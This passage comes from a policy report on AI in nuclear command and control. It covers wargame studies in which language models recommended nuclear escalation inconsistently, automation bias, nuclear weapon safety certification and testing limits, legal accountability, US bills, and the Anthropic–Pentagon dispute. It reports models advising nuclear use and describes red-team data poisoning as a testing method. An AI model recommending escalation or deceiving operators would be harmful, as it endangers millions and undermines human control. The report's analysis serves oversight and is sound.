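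Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, reordering the options each time. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this variation comes from a setting that makes models choose at random among likely answers. Lowering it would make the advice more repeatable but no better founded. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

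The recommendations also depended on the country. Averaged across the models, the rate of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, because some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict than others. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had less effect, increasing the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

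Comparisons with human experts are scarce. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national-security experts the same US–China crisis, but it contained no nuclear options. Payne describes the models as "significantly more aggressive" than the people. Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that the models' responses can be more aggressive and shift when the scenario changes. Their own benchmark has no human answers, so it provides no basis for judging whether threatening nuclear force in 8% or 23% of its scenarios is reckless or normal.

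### Whether anyone would take such advice

AI Frontiers considers these simulations irrelevant because it expects that leaders will neither let a machine decide nor ask one for advice. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence of what China buys openly, but published requests might omit the most secret projects.

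Jensen and colleagues don't support using language models for nuclear decisions either, but they reply that models can still shape the options that reach a leader. For about a quarter of the escalation prompts, a staff officer who pasted a model's recommendation into a briefing could end up proposing a nuclear step or not, depending on which run of the model the officer used.

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) offers some expert opinion on how leaders and advisers would treat such input. It reports on a European Leadership Network workshop whose participants, including former military advisers, strategic analysts and behavioural scientists, worked through a simulated nuclear crisis and discussed where bias had entered. The report contains their judgements but no measurements.

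They described trust in AI as selective. When the software's output matched a group's view, the group took this as confirmation, and one participant said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking". When the output conflicted with their view, groups tended to set it aside without asking about its assumptions or data. Participants also worried that a precise-looking low probability of war could lead leaders to take bigger risks. If trust is selective in this way, AI advice would help least when a leader is confident and wrong. The aircraft experiments could not detect this selective trust because their participants had no strong prior beliefs about the aircraft.

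### Remedies that researchers have tested

Practice with failures is among the best-supported ways to reduce automation bias. Stein reports that aviation training reduces the bias, particularly when instructors make the automation fail during exercises instead of only warning that it might. The training does not eliminate the bias. Nuclear forces could do the same by feeding false tracks into exercises, provided that nobody could mistake them for live data. Exercise data was mistaken for live data in 1979.

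Accountability also helps, but only when people feel it personally. In experiments that Stein reviews, people who felt accountable for their decisions overlooked fewer problems and followed wrong advice less often. Requiring people to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. A signature box saying that an officer has "reviewed the AI output" may therefore achieve very little.

In those experiments, adding a second person did not improve responses to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag, possibly because each person assumed the other was checking. Two officers who watch the same AI display should therefore not count as two independent checks on it. This finding doesn't discredit the two-person rule for launches, which has a different purpose.

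Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three interfaces meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. They asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. One interface required participants to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so willingness to use a tool, which Cartocci and colleagues measured, is a poor guide to whether the tool helps people avoid errors.

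A 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite similarly found that the most effective interfaces encouraged users to question the output and verify it independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust. But a delay that is harmless when choosing ingredients could, in a nuclear alert, use up much of the three minutes within which warning teams must report.

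In the last of three rounds, a European Leadership Network simulation flagged points at which bias might affect the group's decision, without recommending what to do. Pogrebna and Paul give no figures on whether decisions improved. Every group played the rounds in the same order, so any improvement could have come from practice.

Asking officers how they would behave is no substitute for testing them. In flight-simulator research that Stein describes, pilots said beforehand that a false automated alert would not make them shut down an engine, but they did shut it down when the alert came in the simulator.

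## Testing, certification and limits on acceptable risk

Simulator tests show how people and software behave, but someone still has to decide how often a system may fail before it is too dangerous to use. The United States set and published such limits for its nuclear weapons decades ago, but those limits do not cover a launch that a president orders because of a false warning.

### Limits on accidental explosion and launch

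The main figures are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023), a manual that binds everyone who designs, modifies or buys the service's nuclear weapon systems.

| Event | Must be less likely than |
|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion without the signals or flight conditions that prepare a weapon to arm | 1 in 1 billion per weapon, over its time in the stockpile |
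| Nuclear explosion in abnormal conditions, such as an accident | 1 in 1 million per weapon exposed |
| Accidental ignition of a missile's rocket motor | 1 in 10 million per missile, over the system's lifetime |
| A fault that sets off the launch sequence of a land-based missile | 1 in 1 trillion per missile, over the system's lifetime |

The U.S. Air Force's *Design, Evaluation, Troubleshooting, and Maintenance Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994) already contained the same four limits.

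Engineers cannot test a missile a trillion times, so they reach such figures by combining safeguards that would all have to fail together. For example, a missile's motor needs both an arming command and an ignition command, and must not fire on the ignition command alone. If each of two safeguards fails at most once in a million and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a trillion. The manual also requires designs in which no two independent human errors could arm or launch a weapon.

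These limits cover both launches and explosions, but only those caused by faults in the weapon system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), a higher-level instruction than the Air Force manual, sets four general standards, one of which requires measures to prevent deliberate launches except on war orders or "when directed by competent authority". A launch ordered by the president meets that exception even if a false warning prompted the order, so it would breach neither the standard nor any limit in the table.

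The instruction took effect in December 2024 and rewrote the standard on security, replacing a requirement for "adequate security" with one for measures against unauthorised actions "by physical or digital means". However, the existing rules remain in force until the Pentagon and the armed services issue new ones to implement changes to the standards.

### Independent analysis of critical software

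The Department of the Air Force has a separate manual for software, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), which covers programs that handle data used to target, authorise, arm, launch or release a weapon. Any program that can start or alter a critical signal for one of these functions should go through a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, the strictest of three kinds of review.

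A team from a different organisation, with its own management and budget, carries out the analysis. It writes its own tests, looks for sabotage as well as mistakes, and keeps its methods secret from the developers. It should also rebuild the program from the source code and compare it bit for bit with the version the developers delivered. Team members cannot join the developers for at least three years.

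A neural network would have trouble passing the review. The manual states that source code "should be intelligible and easily audited", even if another program generated it. The code that runs a network may be short and readable, but the manual also counts data files and parameters as software if they affect how a weapon system operates. The reviewers would therefore probably have to audit the network's weights, which nobody can understand by reading them. The developers could apply for a deviation from the rules.

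Warning software appears to fall outside this review. In the manual, a critical signal begins with "human intent", the act of an authorised person, and warning and briefing software runs before that act. The manual exempts aircraft mission-planning software because an operator supplies the intent by entering the targets. An AI system could therefore choose a bomber's targets without certification under these rules, as long as a person typed them in. A separate directive covers the safety and security of nuclear command and control, but it is not public.

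Under one of the manual's rules, if a weapon combines two navigation sources that use different physical phenomena, the sources may not need independent review, but the program that merges their data most likely needs the strictest kind of review. This rule would also suit warning systems. A program that merges infrared and radar readings should get the same treatment, because an error in it can cancel the benefit of having two sources.

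The Air Force was rewriting the software manual in June 2025 and expected to publish it later that year, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025). In July 2026 its website still had the 2022 version.

The United States also tests whether launch orders would get through. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* lists simulated electronic launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year and annual launches through the airborne control system. These exercises mainly test the "always" half of the always/never rule, which requires that weapons always work when properly ordered. The performance data are classified, and it is unclear how Strategic Command would measure the reliability of an AI algorithm.

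### A threshold for mistaken launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose a risk limit that would cover false warnings. States would first agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear use. They would then turn this into a number, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year. Each government could decide how to stay under the limit.

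The idea comes from the regulation of civil nuclear power. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material from a reactor accident should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. The commission explains this kind of rule with the example of a skydiver, whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet but can be opened by either a rip-cord or an automatic device.

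A rule about outcomes is attractive here because nuclear-armed states will use AI in different ways and the technology changes faster than any list of required safeguards. Such a rule would also apply to systems with a human in the loop.

Even under this limit, the risk adds up across states and years. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states ran a risk of 1 in 10 million per year for 50 years, the chance of at least one accidental launch would be about 1 in 22,000. At the reactor benchmark of 1 in a million per year, it would be about 1 in 2,200. Saltini and Pan accept that even the lowest achievable risk might be too high.

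To check whether a system meets the limit, they would use event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows each safeguard that could stop it. Suppose that software reports a non-existent threat once in ten years. Other systems fail to correct it 1 time in 100, officers who check the source data miss it 1 time in 100, and the president then orders a launch 1 time in 100. These numbers are invented. The yearly risk is:

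0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

That is 1 in 10 million, so this one cause would reach the limit by itself. If officers miss 1 in 5 of the errors that get past the other systems, perhaps because they rely on the same data as those systems, the risk rises to 2 in a million, which is twenty times the limit.

### How many trials a small number needs

Testing the whole system directly would avoid guessing at each branch of the tree, but it takes a huge number of trials. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing in each trial. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Once that chance has fallen to 5%, testers who have seen no failures can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, because a system that failed more often would rarely have produced such a clean record. Solving for *n* gives a simple rule:

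(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million |

A team that practised ten realistic alerts every day would need more than 800 years to complete three million.

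The proposed limit also applies to the risk per year rather than per alert, which makes testing harder. American command posts held 147 conferences about possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980, or about 100 a year. At that rate, a limit of 1 in 10 million per year allows one mistaken launch in a billion conferences, and testers would need three billion trials to check this.

Past experience is of little help. By the same formula, sixty years without a mistaken launch show only that the yearly risk was below about 5%, even assuming that neither the system nor the world changed in that time.

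Testers can run software through millions of simulated alerts without human operators. These runs are good for finding faults, but they cannot prove a very low failure rate in service, because the simulated attacks reflect the designers' assumptions about what an attack looks like. Variations on one scenario are also not independent trials, since a model that handles one correctly will probably handle the rest.

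### Building the number from parts

Testing safeguards separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together. If three independent safeguards each fail at most 1 time in 100, all three fail together at most once in a million. Testers could check each safeguard with about 300 trials, or 900 in total instead of three million. This works only if the safeguards fail independently, and errors between sensors, algorithms and people can easily be correlated.

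Testers can avoid assuming that people and software make different mistakes by showing officers only false alarms that have already fooled the software. If officers still catch 99 in 100 of these, testers can multiply the software's failure rate by the officers' 1 in 100 to estimate how often a false alarm would fool both. The cases still have to be realistic, and the officers must not know that every alarm is false.

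To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with an unwanted result, such as a false attack report on a commander's screen, and works backwards through everything that could cause it. A fault tree drawn up before June 1980 might have shown that a single failed chip could turn a routine line check into a report of incoming missiles. That would have been useful to know even without an estimate of how often such chips fail.

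The main objection to a numerical limit is that an inaccurate risk estimate creates false confidence. The analysis includes only the failures that analysts thought of, and some of its probabilities are guesses. No experiment can establish how often a president would order a launch on a false warning, for example. If analysts calculated a risk of 1 in 12 million, officials might approve the system because it met the limit, even though the true risk could be well over the limit if one of those probabilities were ten times too low.

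Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods deal poorly with human behaviour, organisations and safety culture. But they argue that pledges of human control also create a false sense of security, and that it would be useful to discover that nobody can quantify the risk. They want states to keep several layers of protection, as civil regulators do, whatever the calculated risk.

Their reply is a fair criticism of the pledges, but it doesn't supply the missing numbers. Event trees and fault trees are more convincing for finding weak points and comparing designs. A government could run its old and new warning software on the same recorded data and count the false alarms from each. This would partly test whether AI had increased the risk, although it would provide little evidence about failures too rare to appear in the recordings.

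### What the civil regulators concluded

Saltini and Pan want to borrow the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approach, but an event tree for AI in nuclear command would require an estimate of how likely an AI component is to fail. Three months before they published their proposal, that agency, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission and the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation stated in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that nobody yet has a way to calculate this. The document deals with power plants and other civil uses, so it is only a comparison, but it casts doubt on part of the proposal.

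The three regulators also doubt that testing alone can provide much assurance, because most AI systems have too many internal states to check. They would rely more on the equipment around the AI for safety. Conventional software can block any output outside a safe range, and a separate, simpler system can take over if the AI fails. Blocking outputs works well for a valve that must stay between two settings, but less well for a warning system, because "attack under way" has to be among the permitted outputs.

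The regulators sort uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the system acts. In the most demanding category, a failure could seriously affect safety and people may be unable to verify the output in time. Warning software under launch on warning would probably fall into this category even with a human in the loop, because the officers have only about three minutes. The regulators add that the consequences of failure may be so severe for some uses that AI would be very hard to justify.

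Low-risk uses can also cause problems indirectly. The regulators describe an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a power plant's turbine. The turbine then has more unnecessary shutdowns, which shut down the reactor and put extra demands on its safety systems. Software that schedules maintenance on missiles or warning radars would need checking for similar side effects.

| | US Air Force weapon rules | Civil regulators' principles |
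|---|---|---|
| Status | Mandatory | Neither requirements nor guidance |
| Numerical limits | Yes, for faults in weapon systems | None for AI |
| Opaque software | Source code should be readable | Other systems should contain its failures |
| Who checks | An independent team, for critical software | Each regulator makes its own assessment |
| After a change | Retesting, or a new independent analysis | Monitoring, and care over retraining |

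The Air Force rules are stricter but depend on people being able to read the software. The civil principles suit neural networks better but do not specify how much evidence is enough. Even if one of the three regulators approves a use, the others do not have to accept a similar one.

### Testing a system that learns

Test, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) must cover more for a trained model than for a system that follows fixed rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a February roundtable of more than 60 people from government, industry and research. Participants described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A general certificate of quality is therefore of little value, and the report proposes separate tests for each nuclear use.

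Some of those tests should use inputs unlike the training data. Testers could leave one type of missile out of the training set and see whether the model recognises it, flags it as unfamiliar or misclassifies it with high confidence. The training data can also slowly stop representing what the system encounters in service, which the civil regulators call data drift. A new family of commercial rockets might cause this in a warning system.

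Other tests should use data designed to deceive the model. A "red team" playing the enemy can alter sensor readings, poison training data or tamper with code, but it can try only the attacks it thinks of.

The people who will use the software need to take part in the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends testing under conditions close to real use, including with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. An exhausted crew might perform worse with a model that scores 99% on its own than with a less accurate model whose mistakes are easier to notice.

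Updates are particularly difficult to certify. When programmers change one part of an ordinary program, the Air Force can use the location of the change to decide how much to retest. Retraining can change weights throughout a network, so the whole network may need retesting. Each retraining also resets the count of failure-free trials to zero. A model that kept learning in service would never stay the same long enough to complete three million trials, so a certified warning model would need fixed weights between updates.

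Moving a model to a new task can change its risks more than it appears to. The civil regulators give the example of an operator who wants to take a camera system that detects fires in an auxiliary building and use it in a room with safety equipment, where the lighting, layout and consequences of a mistake may all be different. For nuclear systems, the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable report suggests requiring new review, testing and authorisation before a support tool takes on a riskier function. Without such a rule, software approved for sorting satellite images could gradually become part of the warning system.

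Logs are useful during normal operation as well as after an accident. If the system records each time an officer rejects its assessment, and whether the officer was right, testers will collect far more evidence from these small errors than from serious failures. A rising rejection rate would also be an early sign of drift.

Finally, the system needs a way to carry on without AI. The Air Force software manual describes a simple device for weapon controls that monitors a regular "keep alive" message from the main processor and switches off all critical functions if the message stops. A warning centre can't just switch off, because losing its picture of the sky during a crisis would be dangerous. It would have to return to the separate sensor displays and the older rule-based software, and crews would have to practise with them. The civil regulators would also want to know who decides to switch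 to the older systems, how the handover works and when the AI may resume.

### Proposals for reviews and a common framework

The Federation of American Scientists' memo asks the government to write a risk assessment framework. It proposes giving the job to Strategic Command, two Pentagon offices, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads. The framework would test how often a model produces false information, how operators behave when using it and how well both withstand attacks. Public tests of false output would not be enough, because the relevant data may be highly classified.

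The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply the framework with Strategic Command. The memo would also bring that office and DARPA into the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the arsenal's modernisation and lacks members who specialise in AI.

The memo's proposal would put AI expertise where the decisions are made, but it sets no pass mark and gives nobody the power to reject a system. It also gives Strategic Command, which wants AI to speed up its work, a leading role in assessing the technology. The Air Force's rules for critical software require much more independence between those who build a system and those who check it. A similar rule for warning software would give the final assessment to people with no stake in whether the software is adopted.

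In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for comprehensive, independent and periodic "AI-informed" fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state.

Such a review could find problems that certification misses, because it would cover more than the weapon system. AI may influence a nuclear decision through intelligence analysis, cyber operations or conventional targeting, even if no certified nuclear component is involved. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also warns that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, including that systems behave largely as designed and that testing can validate them adequately.

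Most of the publicly known progress has been in the older parts of the safety system. The Pentagon has added cybersecurity, supply chains and threats from emerging technologies to its surety programme, and the Air Force has been revising its software rules. Testing of nuclear-related AI is less advanced. Participants in the February 2026 roundtable thought testing was lagging behind the development of new uses, and the resulting report still listed a dedicated testing regime as something for the government to build.

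## Responsibility, law and oversight within each state

Someone has to answer for the decisions a system influences, however well it performs in tests. Su and colleagues note that UN talks on autonomous weapons emphasise accountability, human judgement and the capacity to intervene, but that applying these principles to nuclear weapons remains contentious. The moral case for leaving nuclear decisions to people relies on much the same principles, all of which are weaker when the person in charge does not understand the system's advice.

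### Why a person should decide

A leader can be voted out or tried in court, but software cannot be punished. France's defence ethics committee (2025), in *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, holds that humans are always responsible for how military AI is designed, deployed and used. *AI In The Line Of Fire* describes a "responsibility gap" that opens when AI helps to choose a target. If the advice was bad, the blame might fall on the officer who used the system, on its developers or, in theory, on the system itself. Leaving the decision to a president formally settles who is responsible, but a president who approved a recommendation that nobody had examined would be answering for a judgement that no person had made.

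Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, argues that a commander who cannot understand why an AI recommended a strike "cannot meaningfully authorize it". This is too strict if it means that presidents must understand the software, since they don't understand the physics of radar either. But they can question an officer who understands the physics and is accountable for the answer. There may be no such officer for an opaque model. A fairer requirement is that someone the president can reach in time can explain and defend the assessment.

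A large nuclear war might leave no court or parliament to hold anyone to account. Accountability is therefore most useful beforehand, when officials decide whether to buy, approve or trust a system. As in the experiments that Stein reviewed, it helps only if the officials feel personally accountable.

A forecast does not settle what to do, so leaders also need moral judgement. *AI In The Line Of Fire* asks whether they should act if a model gives a 70% chance that an adversary will launch a second nuclear strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second strike would kill 100,000 people, and that a pre-emptive strike would prevent it but kill 50,000 on the other side. Waiting would then lead to 70,000 deaths on average, more than striking would. If the pre-emptive strike also carried a 10% risk of a wider war that killed another million people, it would lead to 150,000 deaths on average,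 more than waiting would. Many people would think it wrong to kill the 50,000 whatever the averages. A program that outputs only "strike" has an answer to these moral questions built into it, through weights that its developers chose or that it picked up in training.

People can judge terribly, and human leaders ordered the only two nuclear attacks in history. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warns that the world is already vulnerable to irrational behaviour by the few people with sole authority over nuclear weapons. This is a good reason not to add computer errors, as he argues, but also a reason not to rely on one person's conscience. The argument from moral judgement supports giving several people a real chance to object more than it supports sole authority.

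People can also refuse, as Petrov did in effect in 1983 and the Pentagon duty officer in October 1979. The French committee considers doubt about a machine's output legitimate. It wants commanders to be free to decide differently from the system, and to make further checks when they are unsure and have time. It proposes no protection for an officer whose doubts turn out to be wrong.

Officers need grounds to refuse, but launch crews cannot check the warning behind an order, and warning officers who all see the same AI assessment have no independent reason to object. Refusal can also be a mistake, because an officer who rejects a true warning or a valid order breaks the "always" half of the always/never rule. Refusal is probably most useful among warning officers and senior advisers, who can explain their doubts to others before anyone gives an order.

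### What the law of war would ask of the software

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, limits how states may fight. The French committee holds that AI used in military operations falls under the same law as the rest of the operation, so using software for a step does not remove any legal duty.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military targets. Software that proposed nuclear targets would have to distinguish a bomber base from a civilian airport and show how recent its information was. Getto warns that a person who must approve a thousand AI recommendations a day is only rubber-stamping them. Nuclear planners can avoid this in peacetime, when they have time to check each target.

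Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A program can estimate deaths from blast, fire and fallout, but no formula defines "excessive". The military advantage also changes during a war. If an enemy has already fired the missiles from a group of silos, destroying the empty silos achieves little, so a strike that planners considered proportionate in peacetime may no longer be proportionate.

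Armed forces must also take precautions by verifying targets as far as feasible, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. For land-based missiles, they must do all of this before launch.

AI might help with each of these duties. The French committee expects it to improve the distinction between combatants and civilians, make estimates of collateral damage more reliable and help commanders choose a suitable weapon. In nuclear planning, AI might be most valuable for showing that a conventional weapon would be enough.

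Lawyers can review prepared strike options long before a crisis, but not an option that software tailors during an alert. They would have to review that option within the couple of minutes in which General Cotton hoped to deliver it, or else set limits on the software in advance, such as a list of permitted targets and a maximum expected number of civilian deaths.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires member states to review a new weapon, means or method of warfare before adopting it, to determine whether it would break international law. The French committee does not regard AI as a weapon in itself, but some uses of it could be prohibited as methods of warfare whose effects nobody can limit. France reviews a weapon system again if a change to its functions could invalidate the earlier legal opinion, and retraining a targeting model could well be such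 a change.

It is doubtful whether Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers nuclear targeting. When France and Britain joined the protocol, they declared that its rules applied only to conventional weapons. The United States never joined, but the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own rules. France and Britain would still need to review the conventional use of software that proposed both nuclear and conventional targets.

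### Whether any nuclear use could comply

In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to humanitarian law. But it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president cast the deciding vote.

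Nuclear-armed states such as the United States, Britain and France argue that the legality of using nuclear weapons depends on the circumstances. Britain gave the International Court of Justice the example of a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas, which might kill few civilians. Opponents reply that nobody can confine radiation or guarantee that a war would stop after one small strike. The court noted that no state defending such limited use had shown that it was feasible or that it would not escalate. The preamble to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons describes any use as contrary to humanitarian law.

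If the opponents are right, no improvement in AI could make a nuclear strike lawful, and a more precise targeting program would be dangerous because it could make one look lawful. If the nuclear-armed states are right, the law still rules out many strikes, and the quality of the software's estimates could determine which ones. The French committee's opinion does not discuss nuclear deterrence, but its remark about effects that nobody can limit closely resembles the opponents' argument about nuclear weapons.

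### What a lawyer or an inquiry would need to see

Before a strike, a legal adviser would need to know why planners consider each target a military objective, how old the intelligence is, how many civilians the strike would probably kill and which less harmful options exist. The estimate of deaths should be a range and should state its assumptions about wind, shelter and time of day. The adviser should not accept a language model's explanation of why a strike is proportionate, because the explanation may not reflect how the model reached that conclusion.

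An inquiry would need a record of what people did as well as the system's technical data. Investigators would want to know what an officer asked the system, which options the software discarded, who objected and who approved the result. Without a record of the discarded options, they could not tell whether a president chose a nuclear strike over alternatives or never saw any.

Most inquiries would examine false alarms and near misses, as Hart and Goldwater did in 1980. Getto goes further, proposing that the armed forces publish and audit any AI-assisted decision that caused civilian deaths. Full publication is unlikely for nuclear systems because it would show an enemy how to deceive them. A panel with security clearance could read the complete record and publish its conclusions. Copies of the record should be stored far from command posts, which an enemy would probably attack first.

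### France's committee and parliament

The French ethics committee can only advise, and the armed forces minister appoints its 18 members for three years, renewable once. At least eight of them are serving or retired officers or work for the arms procurement agency, so they can understand the technology and the people who use it but are not fully independent of the ministry.

Its January 2025 opinion sets out nine principles and 12 recommendations. Under these, assessing and accepting a risk should remain a human task. The armed forces should formally define who is responsible for command, control and execution, and what manufacturers, programmers, data labellers, users and supervisors each answer for. Operators should report errors, and soldiers should keep the skills to work without AI. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, so it does not impose such duties.

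The committee wants decision-support tools to be robust enough to offer reliable "reflex solutions" when a commander is mentally overloaded. That may be reasonable for a ship under attack by a swarm of drones, but it would be worrying if anyone applied it to nuclear command. In a nuclear alert, an overloaded leader is the person most likely to accept a false warning, and a ready-made answer would make that mistake easier.

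The French parliament has examined AI and deterrence separately. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, lists a January 2023 hearing on the ethics of deterrence with a spokesman for ICAN France, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. A week later, members heard the commander of the strategic air forces behind closed doors. Two years later, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025), the defence committee questioned the head of the military AI agency at a session open to the press. Because they examine the two subjects separately, members could easily overlook the use of AI in nuclear command.

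### Bills in the US Congress

Section 1638 made human control of presidential decisions US policy, and several bills in 2026 would turn part of that policy into a prohibition. Guerra (2024) had already argued for this in *Modernizing Arms Control*. She considered a legal requirement for human oversight essential but insufficient, partly because checking how a model reached its output takes time and could cancel out the speed gained by using it.

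| Proposal in 2026 | Launch decision | Nuclear targeting | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act, Senator Slotkin, March | AI barred | No ban | Limits on three military uses of AI |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, Senator Gillibrand, June | AI barred | AI barred, by her office's account | Named officials who can override the system; notice to Congress |
| Senate committee's defence bill, June | AI barred | No ban | Testing, records and an incident database |
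| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, House members, July | Human approval or oversight for lethal AI-enabled weapons | A non-AI source must confirm AI-generated targets for five years | Commanders verify the targets |

The bar on launch decisions is the least controversial part. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) reserves the decision for the commander in chief. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted similar wording from Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Like the narrow national pledges, the bar would still allow AI to write the warning assessment and rank the strike options.

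The bills differ mainly on targeting. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026) describes a ban on using AI "to target or launch" nuclear weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a milder rule, under which AI may support nuclear targeting but designated people must decide and be able to override or terminate the system. In *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association describes a permission scheme that also covers nuclear command and control, under which senior defence officials would approve a use and notify Congress. The accounts are consistent if the bill bars AI from choosing targets but allows it to help. Kimball wants a clearer rule that prohibits AI-assisted selection of targets, both for war plans and during a nuclear war.

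The House bill would extend the second-source rule from warnings to targets. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) adds that missile defence would be exempt. A five-year trial is sensible only if someone records how often the non-AI source contradicts the software.

The Senate committee's text would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's independent test office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

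By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the annual defence bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a draft on 8 December, so the Senate committee's ban had not become law by then.

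### Who could see a system and stop it

Oversight bodies need access to the system they oversee and some power to act on what they find. Few of the proposals provide both.

| Body | Access to classified systems | Power to stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| French ethics committee | Hearings and visits to units | None |
| Pentagon reviewers under the Coons–Reed bill | Inside the department | Must review a system before it enters service |
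| Congress's defence committees | Depends largely on what the Pentagon shares | 30 days to object to some weapons; Congress can also refuse money |
| Independent auditors, as the Arms Control Association proposes | Not specified | Not specified |

The Coons–Reed bill assigns the pre-service review to the under secretary for research and engineering and a legal review to the Pentagon's general counsel, according to the Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026). The current under secretary, Emil Michael, strongly favours military AI, so the reviewer would also be one of its main promoters. The 30-day objection period covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. PolicyRisk's *S4707* lists "non-weapon systems" among the exemptions from the bill's new review rules, so the rules might not cover software that warns or briefs a president.

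Legislators may also lack the information to identify what to object to. Kimball quotes the head of Strategic Command telling a House committee in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, but the quotation does not specify which systems use AI or how close they are to a launch decision. A useful annual report would list each system that uses AI, its task, the official who approved it, its failures and any change of use since the last report. Most of the list would have to be secret, but cleared legislators could compare it with the previous year's.

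Getto wants people with the right clearance to be able to inspect a model's internal workings. This access would help only if they had the skills to use it and could report to someone outside the command that wants the system. Congress could create an independent team to check warning and advice software, like the teams that check the Air Force's critical weapon software, and forbid deployment until the team approved it.

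### Suppliers and the Anthropic dispute

A company can also restrict what its customers do with its models. In late 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first major AI company to reach a deal for work on classified US military networks. It barred the armed forces from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that these limits were in Anthropic's contracts and in safeguards built into the models. Neither limit mentions nuclear weapons, but software that launched one by itself would presumably count as a fully autonomous weapon.

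In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits and allow "all lawful purposes". A nuclear hypothetical had already soured the talks. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a defence official said Michael had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. The official said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence. The official placed the meeting in January, but *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December and describes hypersonic missiles.

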